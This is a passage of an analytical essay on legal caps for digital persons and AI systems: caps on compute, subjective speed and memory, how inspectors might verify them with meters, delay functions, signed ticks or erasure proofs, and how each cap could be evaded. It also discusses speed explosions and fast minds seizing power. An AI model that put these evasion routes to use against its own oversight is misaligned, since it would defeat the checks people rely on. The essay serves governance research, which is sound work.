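A cap would make the filter's result final, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue against using training compute this way in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In other industries, regulators limit the risk itself. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for that, so Koessler and colleagues would have companies base decisions mainly on a model's measured capabilities. Training compute is a less direct indicator of risk than capabilities are, and they conclude that it should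 not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A cap on a digital person's computing power would use compute to define those conditions.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that training compute works even as a filter. She writes that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that small models increasingly outperform large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. The rules also don't specify exactly which operations count, so developers can exploit the definition. She recommends adjusting the threshold each year based on the models released, and using an index that combines several measures.

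Heim and Koessler reply that a developer with a given algorithm cannot cut compute without also cutting capability. They accept that algorithms improve, but describe this as gradual progress that regulators can follow by updating the threshold. This is a reasonable defence of a filter for models that developers build in broadly similar ways, but it gives little support to a cap on digital persons, who might run on very different algorithms from the start. Two digital persons under the same law at the same time could differ a thousandfold in efficiency.

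A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Some of these may be quite safe by then, while more efficient models below the threshold may be unsafe.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to proposing a real cap. It would use compute thresholds to pause AI development. It concedes that compute is an indirect measure of risk, but argues that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the dangers nobody has thought of. That is a good reason to keep some limit that does not rely on tests. But a compute limit protects against unknown dangers only if they require a lot of compute, and a much more efficient mind might pose them while staying under the limit.

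### Thinking longer instead of training more

Training thresholds have become weaker since 2025, because developers can now get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that multiplying run-time computation by ten is equivalent to about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training computation.

For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU threshold, might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if it were given 10,000 times its usual run-time computation. Those four tenfold increases at run time are worth 2.8 tenfold increases in training. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research system might already outperform a model trained with 10^26 FLOP while staying below that threshold itself.

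Many techniques for improving a model's answers with extra computation stop helping after a certain amount, although OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. Extra computation helps most on long problems and on those with checkable answers, such as proofs and programs. A developer who gives each task a hundred times the computation can also run only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips.

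A regulator could add run-time computation to the total, but Ord points out that whether a model exceeds the threshold would then depend on how people use it as well as on the model itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways to stay under the threshold. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally.

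This counts against a learning cap for digital persons. Someone barred from using more computing power for learning could use more for thinking, and thinking can itself turn into learning. Ord describes how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. A network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure used it thousands of times to look further ahead and find better ones. The network was then trained to predict the results of the search, so that it could produce immediately what had previously taken a long calculation, and the cycle repeated with the improved network. A person does something similar when they work out a method slowly and then practise it until it is a habit, but a learning cap would count only the practice.

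A rate cap does not have this problem, because every operation counts toward it, whatever its purpose. A person already at the cap may do 10,000 times as much thinking about a question, but they have to wait 10,000 times as long for the answer. Of the three, only the rate cap is worth considering further.

### From a power meter to a number of people

An inspector could check a rate cap by reading a power meter and calculating how much computing the electricity can support. An H100 with all its arithmetic units busy performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, counting only the chip's own consumption of roughly 700 watts. A megawatt is a million joules a second, so it supports at most 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Cooling and idle time reduce this to roughly enough for one reference person.

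The inspector can draw that conclusion only by assuming which chips are in the building. If the owner installs chips that are ten times as efficient, the same megawatt runs ten reference persons and the meter reading does not change. An inspector who has counted and identified the chips can correct for this.

The inspector also has to make an assumption about what kind of mind is running. A megawatt of H100s could run about 1,400 minds instead of one if each mind needed 10^15 FLOP/s. Human brains are much more efficient. Each runs on 15 to 20 watts, so a megawatt is enough for at least 50,000 of them. We know of no reason why artificial hardware could never match that efficiency.

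### The limit set by physics

Landauer's principle gives an inspector who knows nothing about the chips a physical bound on ordinary computing. When a machine erases a bit, two possible states, 0 and 1, become one. This lowers the machine's own entropy, so the second law of thermodynamics requires entropy to rise somewhere else, and the machine has to release heat. The minimum heat per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. Experimenters have been trying to reach this minimum in both classical and quantum systems, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, a review by Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025).

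To compare this minimum with a chip, we need to convert erased bits into FLOP. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) counts 128 bits for each operation on double-precision numbers, which occupy 64 bits each. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. One FLOP costs at least 128 × 3 × 10^-21 joules, or about 3.8 × 10^-19 joules.
2. One joule therefore pays for at most 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly two million times what an H100 achieves.
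3. One megawatt pays for at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP/s, enough for 2.6 million reference persons.

By this count, the reference person could run on about 0.4 watts. The figure of 128 bits is a convention, and arithmetic on shorter numbers would erase fewer bits. But the exact number hardly matters, because if a megawatt could power anywhere from one person to 2.6 million, the bound is far too loose to enforce a cap.

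The same physics suggests that some emulations would do a lot of unnecessary work. On 20 watts, a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An emulation at the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range would perform over a thousand times that many operations a second, so most of them would probably simulate physical detail rather than anything the brain computes. Carlsmith uses a similar argument to bound the FLOP/s that the brain's tasks require, though he does not consider it conclusive.

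Reversible computing avoids even Landauer's bound, because the bound applies only when a machine loses information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its input.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to convert any computation into reversible steps. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The machine records its whole history as it runs, so it never erases anything. It can then copy out the answer and run backwards to clear the history. In principle each step can use as little energy as the designer likes, so a meter reading, however low, no longer implies a maximum number of operations.

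The method needs extra memory. In Bennett's original version, the history can grow as long as the computation itself. Later versions use less memory but more time, and nobody knows whether it is possible in general to avoid both the extra memory and the extra time. If the machine overwrites old data instead of clearing it reversibly, it still uses the energy that erasure requires. This could be a problem for a digital person, who would keep needing memory for new experiences.

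A computer that uses very little energy would probably also have to run slowly. Condon and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in a cylinder. If you push the piston in slowly, you can recover all the work later by letting it out slowly, but if you push it in quickly, you lose some of the work for good. The slower computer would need more hardware to reach the same FLOP/s, so an inspector could still get some evidence of its computing power by counting the hardware.

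According to Condon and colleagues, reversible devices are not ready for widespread use. For now, an inspector can get a useful bound on computing power by combining a meter reading with a list of the chips. But a law written for the long term should not contain a fixed conversion from watts to operations.

### Would a compute cap work?

A cap on computing power does not track dangerous capability well, because no single level is right for every mind. A level that lets emulations live normally leaves a more efficient mind with far too much spare computing power. If every digital person ran on the same design, the cap would track danger much better, since limiting the rate of computation limits speed, copies and size together. But the law would then have to enforce the design as well as the cap.

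A high rate cap might still be useful against extreme concentrations of power. The world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips could together perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so a cap of 10^20 would limit one person, with all their copies, to half a per cent of the total. The law could set the cap as a share of the world's computing power, following Hooker's suggestion of a moving threshold, so that it would not become stricter as hardware spreads. The cap would prevent anyone from becoming dominant just by buying more hardware, but it would not prevent them from doing so with better software.

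The stronger part of the case for a cap is that outsiders can check how much computing power is used, at least in known data centres, though they could miss hidden hardware. But computing power is easier to check than to interpret, so it works better as a trigger for scrutiny than as a cap. An official could ask why someone needs ten times the usual amount, and a person with an inefficient brain could explain.

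## A cap on subjective speed

Under a cap on computing power, an efficient emulation can think far more than a wasteful one. A cap on subjective speed would treat the two alike, because it limits how much subjective time a person lives through per hour of clock time, regardless of how many operations that takes.

### Measuring speed

A simulator moves an emulated brain forward in small steps, each covering a fixed amount of simulated time, such as a tenth of a millisecond. Subjective speed is simulated time divided by clock time, so an outsider can measure it with only a step count and a clock. With steps of that size, the person's speed is 1 if the simulator runs 10,000 steps per second and 2 if it runs 20,000.

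Asking a digital person whether time seems to pass quickly or slowly would not reveal their subjective speed. Mogensen (2025) points out in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that time would seem to pass neither quickly nor slowly to a mind running at its normal rate, whether it belonged to a hummingbird, a human or a fast emulation.

The definition works for an emulation because a biological brain sets the standard for what one second of its activity contains. A mind that engineers design from scratch has no biological brain to compare it with. Its program also runs in steps, but one step might contain a single comparison or a whole chain of reasoning, and there is no standard for how many steps make up a second of experience.

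An authority could use a proxy for subjective speed, such as how quickly the mind perceives or reacts, but research on animals shows why this is unreliable. A flickering light looks steady to humans at about 60 flashes a second, while the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can still see the flicker at up to 146. By that measure the bird's speed is 2.4 times ours, and some flies would score more than 5. This doesn't mean that a fly does five times as much thinking as we do in the same period. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* treats such findings only as clues, since nobody can observe another creature's experience directly.

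The substitutes can give conflicting results even for one person. People in life-threatening accidents often report that time slowed down and their thoughts sped up, but an experiment that Mogensen cites found that people did not perceive rapid events more sharply during a frightening free fall. Engineers designing a mind could set each of these rates separately, for example by making it react at human speed but reason a million times faster than a human.

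Editing an emulation creates the same problem. If a person replaces part of their brain with a module that reasons faster, they fit more thinking into each simulated second while their official speed stays at 1. So the definition is reliable only for emulations with little or no editing.

### What speed costs

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Brains do most of their work in parallel, so an engineer can speed up an emulation by giving each processor fewer neurons to simulate.

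The chapter *Scales* in Hanson's book estimates the upper end of this range in two ways. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times as fast as the 0.5 to 120 metres per second of signals in nerve fibres. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second. A program that needed 10,000 switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires would finish in about a millionth of the time the neuron takes.

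Fast people would also have to live close together for meetings in virtual reality to feel natural, because signals must arrive within the participants' reaction time. Hanson puts the limit at 15 kilometres for people running at 1,000 times human speed. That fits a human reaction time of a tenth of a second, which shrinks to a ten-thousandth of a second at that speed, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. The table scales the reference person's computing power in proportion to speed, and this distance in inverse proportion.

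| Subjective speed | Experienced time in an eight-hour day | Computing power needed | Greatest distance for a natural meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 10^18 FLOP/s | 15,000 km |
| 10 | 3 days | 10^19 FLOP/s | 1,500 km |
| 1,000 | 11 months | 10^21 FLOP/s | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | about 900 years | 10^24 FLOP/s | 15 m |

For now, nobody could run the reference person at a million times human speed, because using all the world's frontier AI chips together would only allow a speed of about 20,000 times human speed. But a mind that needs only 10^15 FLOP/s at human speed could run at a million times that speed on about a twentieth of those chips.

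These figures assume that cost stays proportional to speed, but it will probably rise faster. Chips use more energy per operation at higher clock rates. Spreading the brain over more chips avoids this but requires more communication. Suppose each chip simulates a small cube of brain tissue and exchanges signals only with the chips next to it. Running the person 1,000 times faster then takes 1,000 times as many chips, each simulating a cube with a thousandth of the original volume. Each chip does as much arithmetic per second as before, but the cube's surface shrinks only to a hundredth, so the chip has to exchange ten times as many signals per second with its neighbours. At a million times the speed, it exchanges a hundred times as many. Eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for signals, and adding more chips no longer makes the person run faster.

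Hanson would agree that costs rise steeply above some speed, and *Scales* allows that energy and cooling could lower that speed. The disagreement is over what that speed is. High costs would keep most people slow even without a law, but would not stop a government or rich company that badly wanted a fast strategist, so a cap would matter most for these buyers.

### Does speed make a person dangerous?

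In Chalmers's calculation, machines design ever faster successors and in theory pass every finite speed within four years. This is an example of a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

Somebody also has to build each new generation of computers, which Sotala gives as an example of a bottleneck. Suppose this takes three months, however fast the designers think, on top of the two years of experienced time Chalmers allows for the design. The first ten doublings then take about six and a half years, and each later one takes just over three months. This is no longer an explosion in the mathematical sense, though it is still extraordinarily fast. If a cap held the designers at human speed, every doubling would take two years and three months, and ten would take more than 22 years. The designers could still use the new computers to run more copies of themselves,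 but not to think faster.

Hanson doubts that speed matters so much. He expects an economy of emulations to double in size every few weeks, mainly because competition would be stronger and factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce other capital. He thinks emulations' ability to run faster than humans "should not much increase growth". The reason may be his claim that cost is proportional to speed. If he is right, running one person at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as running 1,000 people at human speed, and produces the same total amount of thinking.

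But someone can seize power without making the economy grow any faster, and Hanson's account of work shows how speed could help them. He expects managers to run fast and supervise more people, because fast emulations can coordinate more tasks. A very fast programmer might spend a subjective lifetime on one software system. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, partly because leaders could run faster than everyone else. A very fast person plotting alone doesn't have to explain the plan to a thousand conspirators or trust them to keep it secret. If a parliament takes a week to debate an emergency law, a person running at 1,000 times human speed has about 19 subjective years to prepare for it.

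The physical world limits what such a person can do with the time. If a bacterial culture takes two days to grow, they have to wait more than five subjective years for the result. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research showing that practice improves a skill only when it comes with good feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters get quick, clear feedback and become very good, while intelligence analysts often never learn whether they were right and benefit much less from experience. Some things are also hard to predict however long one thinks. To forecast the weather further ahead, meteorologists need more measurements, and small errors in those measurements grow with time.

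A fast person would therefore gain most in fields where a computer can supply the feedback, such as mathematics and programming, and less in drug development or politics. Hacking is largely programming, so a fast person could practise on copies of common software for subjective centuries before attacking a real target.

Sotala also argues that humans are probably not close to the limits of prediction. In a forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They usually had no special expertise in the subject, and much of their success came from working through the many things that could make a forecast true or false. More time to think might help with that even without new data. Sotala concludes that AI systems could plausibly become dominant within days or weeks. He means only that nothing known rules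 this out, but that is enough to justify taking speed seriously, because a society with only days to respond cannot correct its mistakes.

### What the cap takes away

Suppose a digital person has 80 years of experience ahead of them. They would live through it in eight calendar years at ten times human speed, or in 80 at human speed. A cap that slows them down reduces how much they think per calendar day but not how much they think over their life. Whether this makes them worse off depends partly on how time relates to welfare, which is still debated.

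*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis posted online, argues that we should measure wellbeing in subjective time. It first tries to show that a simulated person's experience speeds up and slows down with their computer. If the program ran slowly but the experience kept its normal pace, the person could experience talking to you before the conversation took place, which is absurd. The thesis then argues that wellbeing is valuable because of the person it happens to, so what matters is how much happens to that person. If we measured by the clock instead, someone who lived 80 happy subjective years at 1,000 times human speed would have had only 29 days of happiness, a result that *The Value of Time* (2015) calls "interesting and perhaps awkward".

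Mogensen argues that how long an experience seems to last does not matter in itself. On one theory, events seem longer when our thoughts run faster relative to them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. But it is hard to see why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving faster.

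The harder case is a simulation in which everything speeds up together, including the pain. Mogensen rejects the inference, which many people make, that the computer's speed cannot affect the simulated person's welfare because the person can't tell the difference. If one pain lasts two seconds and another lasts one, and every moment of the longer pain matches some moment of the shorter, the sufferer might be unable to tell them apart, yet the longer pain seems worse. A commenter on Mogensen's online summary replies with two identical brains that go through exactly the same physical events, one of them in half the time. If every thought and wince occurs once in each brain, it is hard to say what more the slower one has suffered.

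A legislature can set a speed cap without settling the debate over whether welfare depends on subjective time or clock time. If it depends on subjective time, slowing a life of fixed experienced length doesn't change its total welfare. If it depends on clock time, a happy person gains from being slower because their happiness lasts longer. People in chronic pain would have the strongest complaint, because on the clock-time view they would suffer for longer under the cap.

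This assumes that the person will get to live their 80 years. Hanson notes that slow emulations are very cheap to keep running, but that the instability of the civilisation around them limits how long they can expect to last. If a war destroys the hardware in 20 years, a person at ten times human speed has already lived all 80 years, while a person at human speed loses 60. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's estimates of the slowest speed worth running, below which storing the mind costs more than running it and slowing down further saves little. His middle estimate is a tenth of a billionth of human speed, at which a person who had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Nobody would set a cap that low, but any cap makes people depend more on the future going well.

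People also care about what happens outside their own minds. A reader of *The Subject in Subjective Time* comments that both kinds of time matter to them, because they could miss a chance to change the world. A capped person has fewer thoughts before an election or a friend's death. Some harmless people would also need speed for practical reasons. According to Hanson, the faster a mind runs, the smaller the body it finds natural to control, and at 1,000 times human speed that body is about a millimetre tall. By the same rule, someone who wanted to live in a robot 17 centimetres tall would need to run at about ten times human speed, and a cap at human speed would make them clumsy.

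### Checking how fast someone thinks

The obvious way to test someone's subjective speed is to ask a question and time the answer. If the question is new and would take an ordinary person an hour of unbroken thought, someone who answers within a minute must be very fast or have had help from copies or tools. A slow answer doesn't show that someone is within the cap, because a fast thinker can wait before replying. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-second pause in a conversation gives a person almost 17 minutes to choose their words.

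Cryptography offers a way to prove that time has passed. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, study calculations that require a set number of steps, one after another, but whose results anyone can check quickly. Boneh and colleagues divide such a function into three procedures:

1. Setup takes the number of steps, T, and produces public parameters.
2. Evaluation takes an input and produces a unique output with a proof. This requires T steps, even on many processors.
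3. Verification checks the output and proof much faster, in a time that grows only with a power of the logarithm of T.

One common design squares a large number, keeps the remainder after dividing by another large number, and repeats this T times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers do not speed it up. In the talk *Verifiable delay functions*, Boneh explains that the output should look completely random to anyone who has not spent the time. Some designs have a trapdoor, a secret that lets anyone who knows it get the answer quickly. In *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, Wesolowski (2018) sets up such a function so that nobody knows the secret, including the people who run the setup.

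Proving that a person's speed is at most L means proving that simulated time is at most L times clock time. This requires a minimum for clock time and a maximum for simulated time, and a delay function provides only the minimum. Suppose the simulator regularly records a fingerprint of the person's state and uses it as the input to the next delay. The chain of outputs would prove that at least a certain amount of clock time passed between recorded states, but not how much the person thought in between, because a separate machine could compute the delay function while the person lived through a thousand simulated years.

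The minimum also depends on the fastest hardware available. If someone secretly builds a chip that squares numbers ten times faster than the authority thought possible, the proven delay shrinks to a tenth.

A more direct method is to control when the simulator may advance. Nobody appears to have published a design for this, but existing techniques suggest one:

1. The simulator sends a fresh random number to an outside timekeeper.
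2. The timekeeper signs the number and returns it, at most ten times a second for each registered person.
3. The simulator checks the signature, advances the brain by at most a tenth of a second multiplied by the cap, and sends another number.

Attestation would confirm that the machine runs this simulator, unaltered. The fresh numbers would prevent the machine's owner from storing old signatures and using them all at once. The timekeeper would have no access to the person's thoughts, and if the simulator kept sending numbers while the person was paused, the numbers would not reveal when the person was awake.

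This system would give the timekeeper the power to suspend anyone by refusing to answer. A network failure would also suspend people. A sealed clock inside each machine would avoid both problems, but owners would have a reason to break the seal and make the clock run fast.

Signed ticks also limit only the simulator that waits for them, not the person's tools or a stolen copy on hidden hardware. The timekeeper could limit how many program steps a designed mind runs per second, but its designers would decide how much thinking to put into each step.

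Hanson raises a related problem in discussing elections. He thinks that giving every emulation one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible, "although it requires intrusive monitoring". An election authority would have to track how fast each person ran over time, and voters would want to exaggerate their speed. A cap requires less information, because the timekeeper only needs to know whether someone exceeds the limit. Hanson's warning therefore applies less to a cap on registered machines than to speed-weighted voting, but it still applies to the search for unregistered machines, which could be very intrusive.

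### Where a speed cap would help

A speed cap is worth having for emulations whose design stays close to that of a human brain. It would slow a speed explosion to a pace that institutions might keep up with, and most harmless people would lose little permanently. Unlike a compute cap, it would also prevent an emulation from running faster as it became more efficient.

The cap could be higher than 1. A cap of 10 would allow the small robot bodies and most other harmless uses, and would limit an opponent to 70 subjective days of preparation during a week's delay in parliament. The right level depends on how quickly the rest of society can respond. The law could also let the police run faster than the people they investigate.

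A cap on subjective speed does not limit what a digital person can eventually work out, or how many copies of themselves they can set to work on a problem at human speed. It hardly works for designed minds, because nobody can say what would count as human speed for them.

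## A cap on memory

A cap on memory avoids the problem that designed minds pose for a speed cap, since a bit is the same unit in every mind. But a law would have to specify which kind of memory it limits. Storage is the space a computer needs to hold a mind's whole state, so that it can stop and later restart the person. Retained knowledge is what the person has learned and can still recall or recognise. Working memory is the few items they can keep in mind at once, such as the digits of a phone number.

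### How much a mind stores

Estimates of storage usually start from synapses, the connections between neurons, because learning changes their strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, worked out how precisely a brain sets that strength. In the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, they looked for pairs of synapses that connect the same nerve fibre to the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in size is a sign of imprecision.

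In 17 such pairs, sizes typically varied by 8% around the pair's average, while the largest synapses were 60 times the size of the smallest. For an observer to judge correctly 69% of the time which of two sizes is larger, the larger must exceed the smaller by about 17%. Twenty-six steps of that size cover the whole range, and specifying one of 26 levels takes 4.7 bits.

*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) multiplies this figure by 7,000 synapses for each of 86 billion neurons and gets 2.8 × 10^15 bits, or about 350 terabytes. *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015) assumes only 1,000 synapses per neuron and gets 4.6 × 10^14 bits. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) allows about six bytes per synapse and gets 4.8 × 10^16 bits, or six petabytes. A full description must record which neurons a synapse connects, and identifying one neuron among 10^11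 takes about 37 bits. We can give the reference person 350 terabytes, but the true figure could easily be ten times as large.

### How much a person remembers

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated what people had learned from their performance on memory tests, rather than from their synapses. His estimates were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the main method. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many questions were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory helped. Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to remove the effect of good guessing. He then divided the information remembered by the time spent learning it, and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material.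 At that rate, 70 years of 16-hour days add up to about 3 × 10^9 bits.

The estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and Merkle thinks it is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Still, a separate calculation also gives a small number. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an adult's knowledge of English takes 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of those bits store the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, at about 300 bits each.

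The reference person's storage is 2.8 million times Landauer's figure, partly because a synapse count includes everything an ideal observer could read off the synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a real network has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons, which is much harder. Bartol and colleagues found that synapses are too noisy for a single signal to reveal their strength. The brain also stores a lot of information redundantly, and *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* divides its raw estimate by ten for this reason alone. Many synapses probably support abilities that Landauer's tests took for granted, such as seeing the pictures.

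Landauer speculated that people may recall things flexibly and creatively because they have far more hardware than their memories require. If so, an engineer could not simply compress an emulation to 125 megabytes. But a designed mind might store knowledge much more efficiently than a brain. The reference person needs 350 terabytes just to exist, and a cap set at that level would let such a mind hold as much information as 2.8 million people remember.

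### Which kind of memory makes a person dangerous?

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose a cap on the memory of an artificial general intelligence. They consider anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the machine could keep a copy of Wikipedia and have direct access to all human knowledge. They would prefer a limit of about 10 megabytes. The reference person needs 35,000 times as much memory as the 10-gigabyte limit allows.

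Storing Wikipedia adds little to what a person can do if they can already read it online. Dangerous knowledge can take very little space. A thousand pages of plain text fill about two megabytes, so a person could memorise detailed instructions for a weapon under any cap that left them able to function. But a harmless person who recorded all 80 years of their life as video at five megabits a second would need 1.6 petabytes, more than four times the storage of the reference person's mind.

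Working memory is more closely connected to capability. A person has to keep several things in mind at once to compare two plans or follow a proof. *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* cites research showing that working memory capacity is highly correlated with IQ. This doesn't establish that enlarging a person's working memory would make them reason better, since something else, such as control of attention, might improve both. But the human limit is so low that raising it could plausibly matter a great deal. The psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items in 1956, and *Working Memory Capacity* describes it as a few thoughts at once.

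Sotala suggests that parallel hardware could act as a larger working memory. Part of his reasoning is that there is a limit to how much such hardware can speed up a program. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors make it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. With f at 95%, a thousand processors make the program only about 20 times as fast, but they could instead handle a larger problem in the same time. Sotala adds that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. These correlations support his suggestion only indirectly, because larger brains may also differ from smaller ones in other ways.

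A storage cap would hardly affect any of this. Commenters on *one minute every moment* disagree about how many bits working memory holds. One infers at least 2,000 from a memory champion who memorised 630 digits, while another replies that such champions probably rely on long-term memory. Even if the figure is 2,000 bits, a working memory a thousand times larger would add less than a billionth to the reference person's storage. An emulation might need extra neurons to use it, but 5% more neurons would add only about 5% to the storage. A cap tight enough to prevent that would also exclude people who have 5% more synapses than average.

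The law could cap working memory by limiting how many items a person may keep in mind. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would allow their machine two or three at a time. But an outsider could count the items only by inspecting the person's thoughts or by testing the person, who could deliberately fail. Limiting the computer's fast memory, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggest, would not work for an emulation. The simulator may need any synapse at any moment, so the whole brain has to be in fast memory.

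### Recomputing instead of remembering

A person who runs out of storage can often recompute results instead of storing them. Engineers once looked up logarithms in printed tables, but a pocket calculator computes each one on demand. A capped person could likewise discard the intermediate results of a long calculation and recompute them when needed, though this would take longer.

In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that this exchange can in principle go much further than most experts had thought. His theorem concerns multitape Turing machines, mathematical models of a computer that reads and writes on several tapes. If such a machine can answer a yes-or-no question in t steps, another can answer it with working memory proportional to √(t log t). The best earlier result, from the 1970s, was t/log t. For 10^18 steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound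 is about two petabytes and the new one about one gigabyte.

The proof divides the calculation into blocks of b steps. The result of each block depends on only a few earlier blocks, so the dependencies form a tree about t/b levels high, with the final answer at the top. A procedure that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024 can evaluate this tree by reusing the same memory. It needs space proportional to b for the current block, plus about (t/b) log b to keep track of its place in the tree. Larger blocks increase the first amount and reduce the second, and the total is smallest when b is around the square root of t log t.

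No digital person could use this method to get around a cap:

- The time needed to evaluate a block grows exponentially with b. In the example b is several billion, so the number of steps would itself have billions of digits. Williams leaves open whether a faster trade-off is possible.
- The bound covers only working memory and leaves out the input. For an emulation, the input would include the whole state of the brain, which still has to be stored somewhere.
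- Williams has not extended the theorem to all machines that can jump to any address in memory, as ordinary computers do. It does extend to those whose pattern of access is easy to predict, which might include a simulator that updates synapses in a fixed order.

The theorem undermines one argument for a memory cap, that any problem that takes an enormous number of steps must need a similarly enormous memory. In practice, the simpler kind of recomputing matters more. A person with spare time or computing power can often recompute what they can't store, so a memory cap alone would mostly slow them down.

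### Otto's notebook

Whoever sets a cap also has to decide where a person's memory ends. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease, Otto, who writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Their reasons are that Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote down its contents because he had accepted them as true.

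If the cap ignores outside records, a digital person could move their extra memories into a file on another computer and read them back whenever they liked. With a fast enough connection, they might not notice that the memories were stored elsewhere. If the cap counts outside records, it extends to diaries, online accounts and perhaps whole libraries, and a person with a damaged memory could break the law by keeping notes.

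Legislators might adopt Clark and Chalmers's conditions and count only records that the person always has at hand and trusts without checking. This would exclude most libraries, but an inspector would have to find out what the person trusts, and the person could evade the rule by glancing over each record before relying on it. Legislators could instead limit how fast data enters the mind from outside, which a traffic meter could check. Trazzi and Yampolskiy similarly want their machine to retrieve data more slowly than humans do, though they admit that nobody has a clear estimate of how fast that is. Such a rule would limit access to outside memory rather than its size, and the person could still use a program that searched the library and sent back a short answer.

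### Filling a disk to show that it is full

Cryptographers have developed proofs of space, in which a device shows that it has set aside a certain amount of storage. The device fills its disk with a table in which every entry is a hash of several earlier ones, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the table. Later the verifier asks for a few entries at random. A device that has deleted the table has to recompute them, which takes much longer than looking them up. Like a proof of work, a proof of space establishes only a minimum, so the device may have more storage than it has shown.

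Proofs of secure erasure, which Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced in 2010, can establish a maximum. They wanted to be sure that a small device, such as a sensor, contained no hidden malware before they installed new software. The method adapts to a cap as follows:

1. The inspector establishes that the device can hold M bits in total.
2. The inspector sends it E random bits. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device has to give up E bits of space to hold them.
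3. The device computes a fingerprint of the data, using a key that the inspector sends at the end.
4. If the fingerprint is correct, at most M − E bits are left for everything else.

For example, if the reference person lives on a machine with 400 terabytes and the cap is 350, the inspector fills the other 50 with random bits. This takes about 11 hours over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and the inspector learns nothing about the person's mind. The machine must not be able to move data elsewhere during the test. It must also keep the random bits afterwards, and the inspector must check them without warning, or the person could delete them as soon as the test was over. It would be simpler to remove the spare disks if nobody else uses the machine.

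The bound applies only to the device the inspector knows about, and storage is much easier to hide than processors. About 18 hard drives of 20 terabytes each could hold the reference person's entire state. Drives that are switched off use no power and give off no heat, so an inspector looking for unusual power use or cooling equipment would not detect them.

Storage is also cheap compared with computing. AI Impacts points out that an emulation needs about the same amount of memory however slowly it runs. If computing costs C at human speed and memory costs M, the total cost at s times human speed is sC + M. The slowest speed Hanson considers worth running is roughly where the two terms are equal, so his middle estimate of one ten-billionth of human speed implies that C is about ten billion times M. For anyone running near human speed, the price of storage would hardly discourage hoarding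 it.

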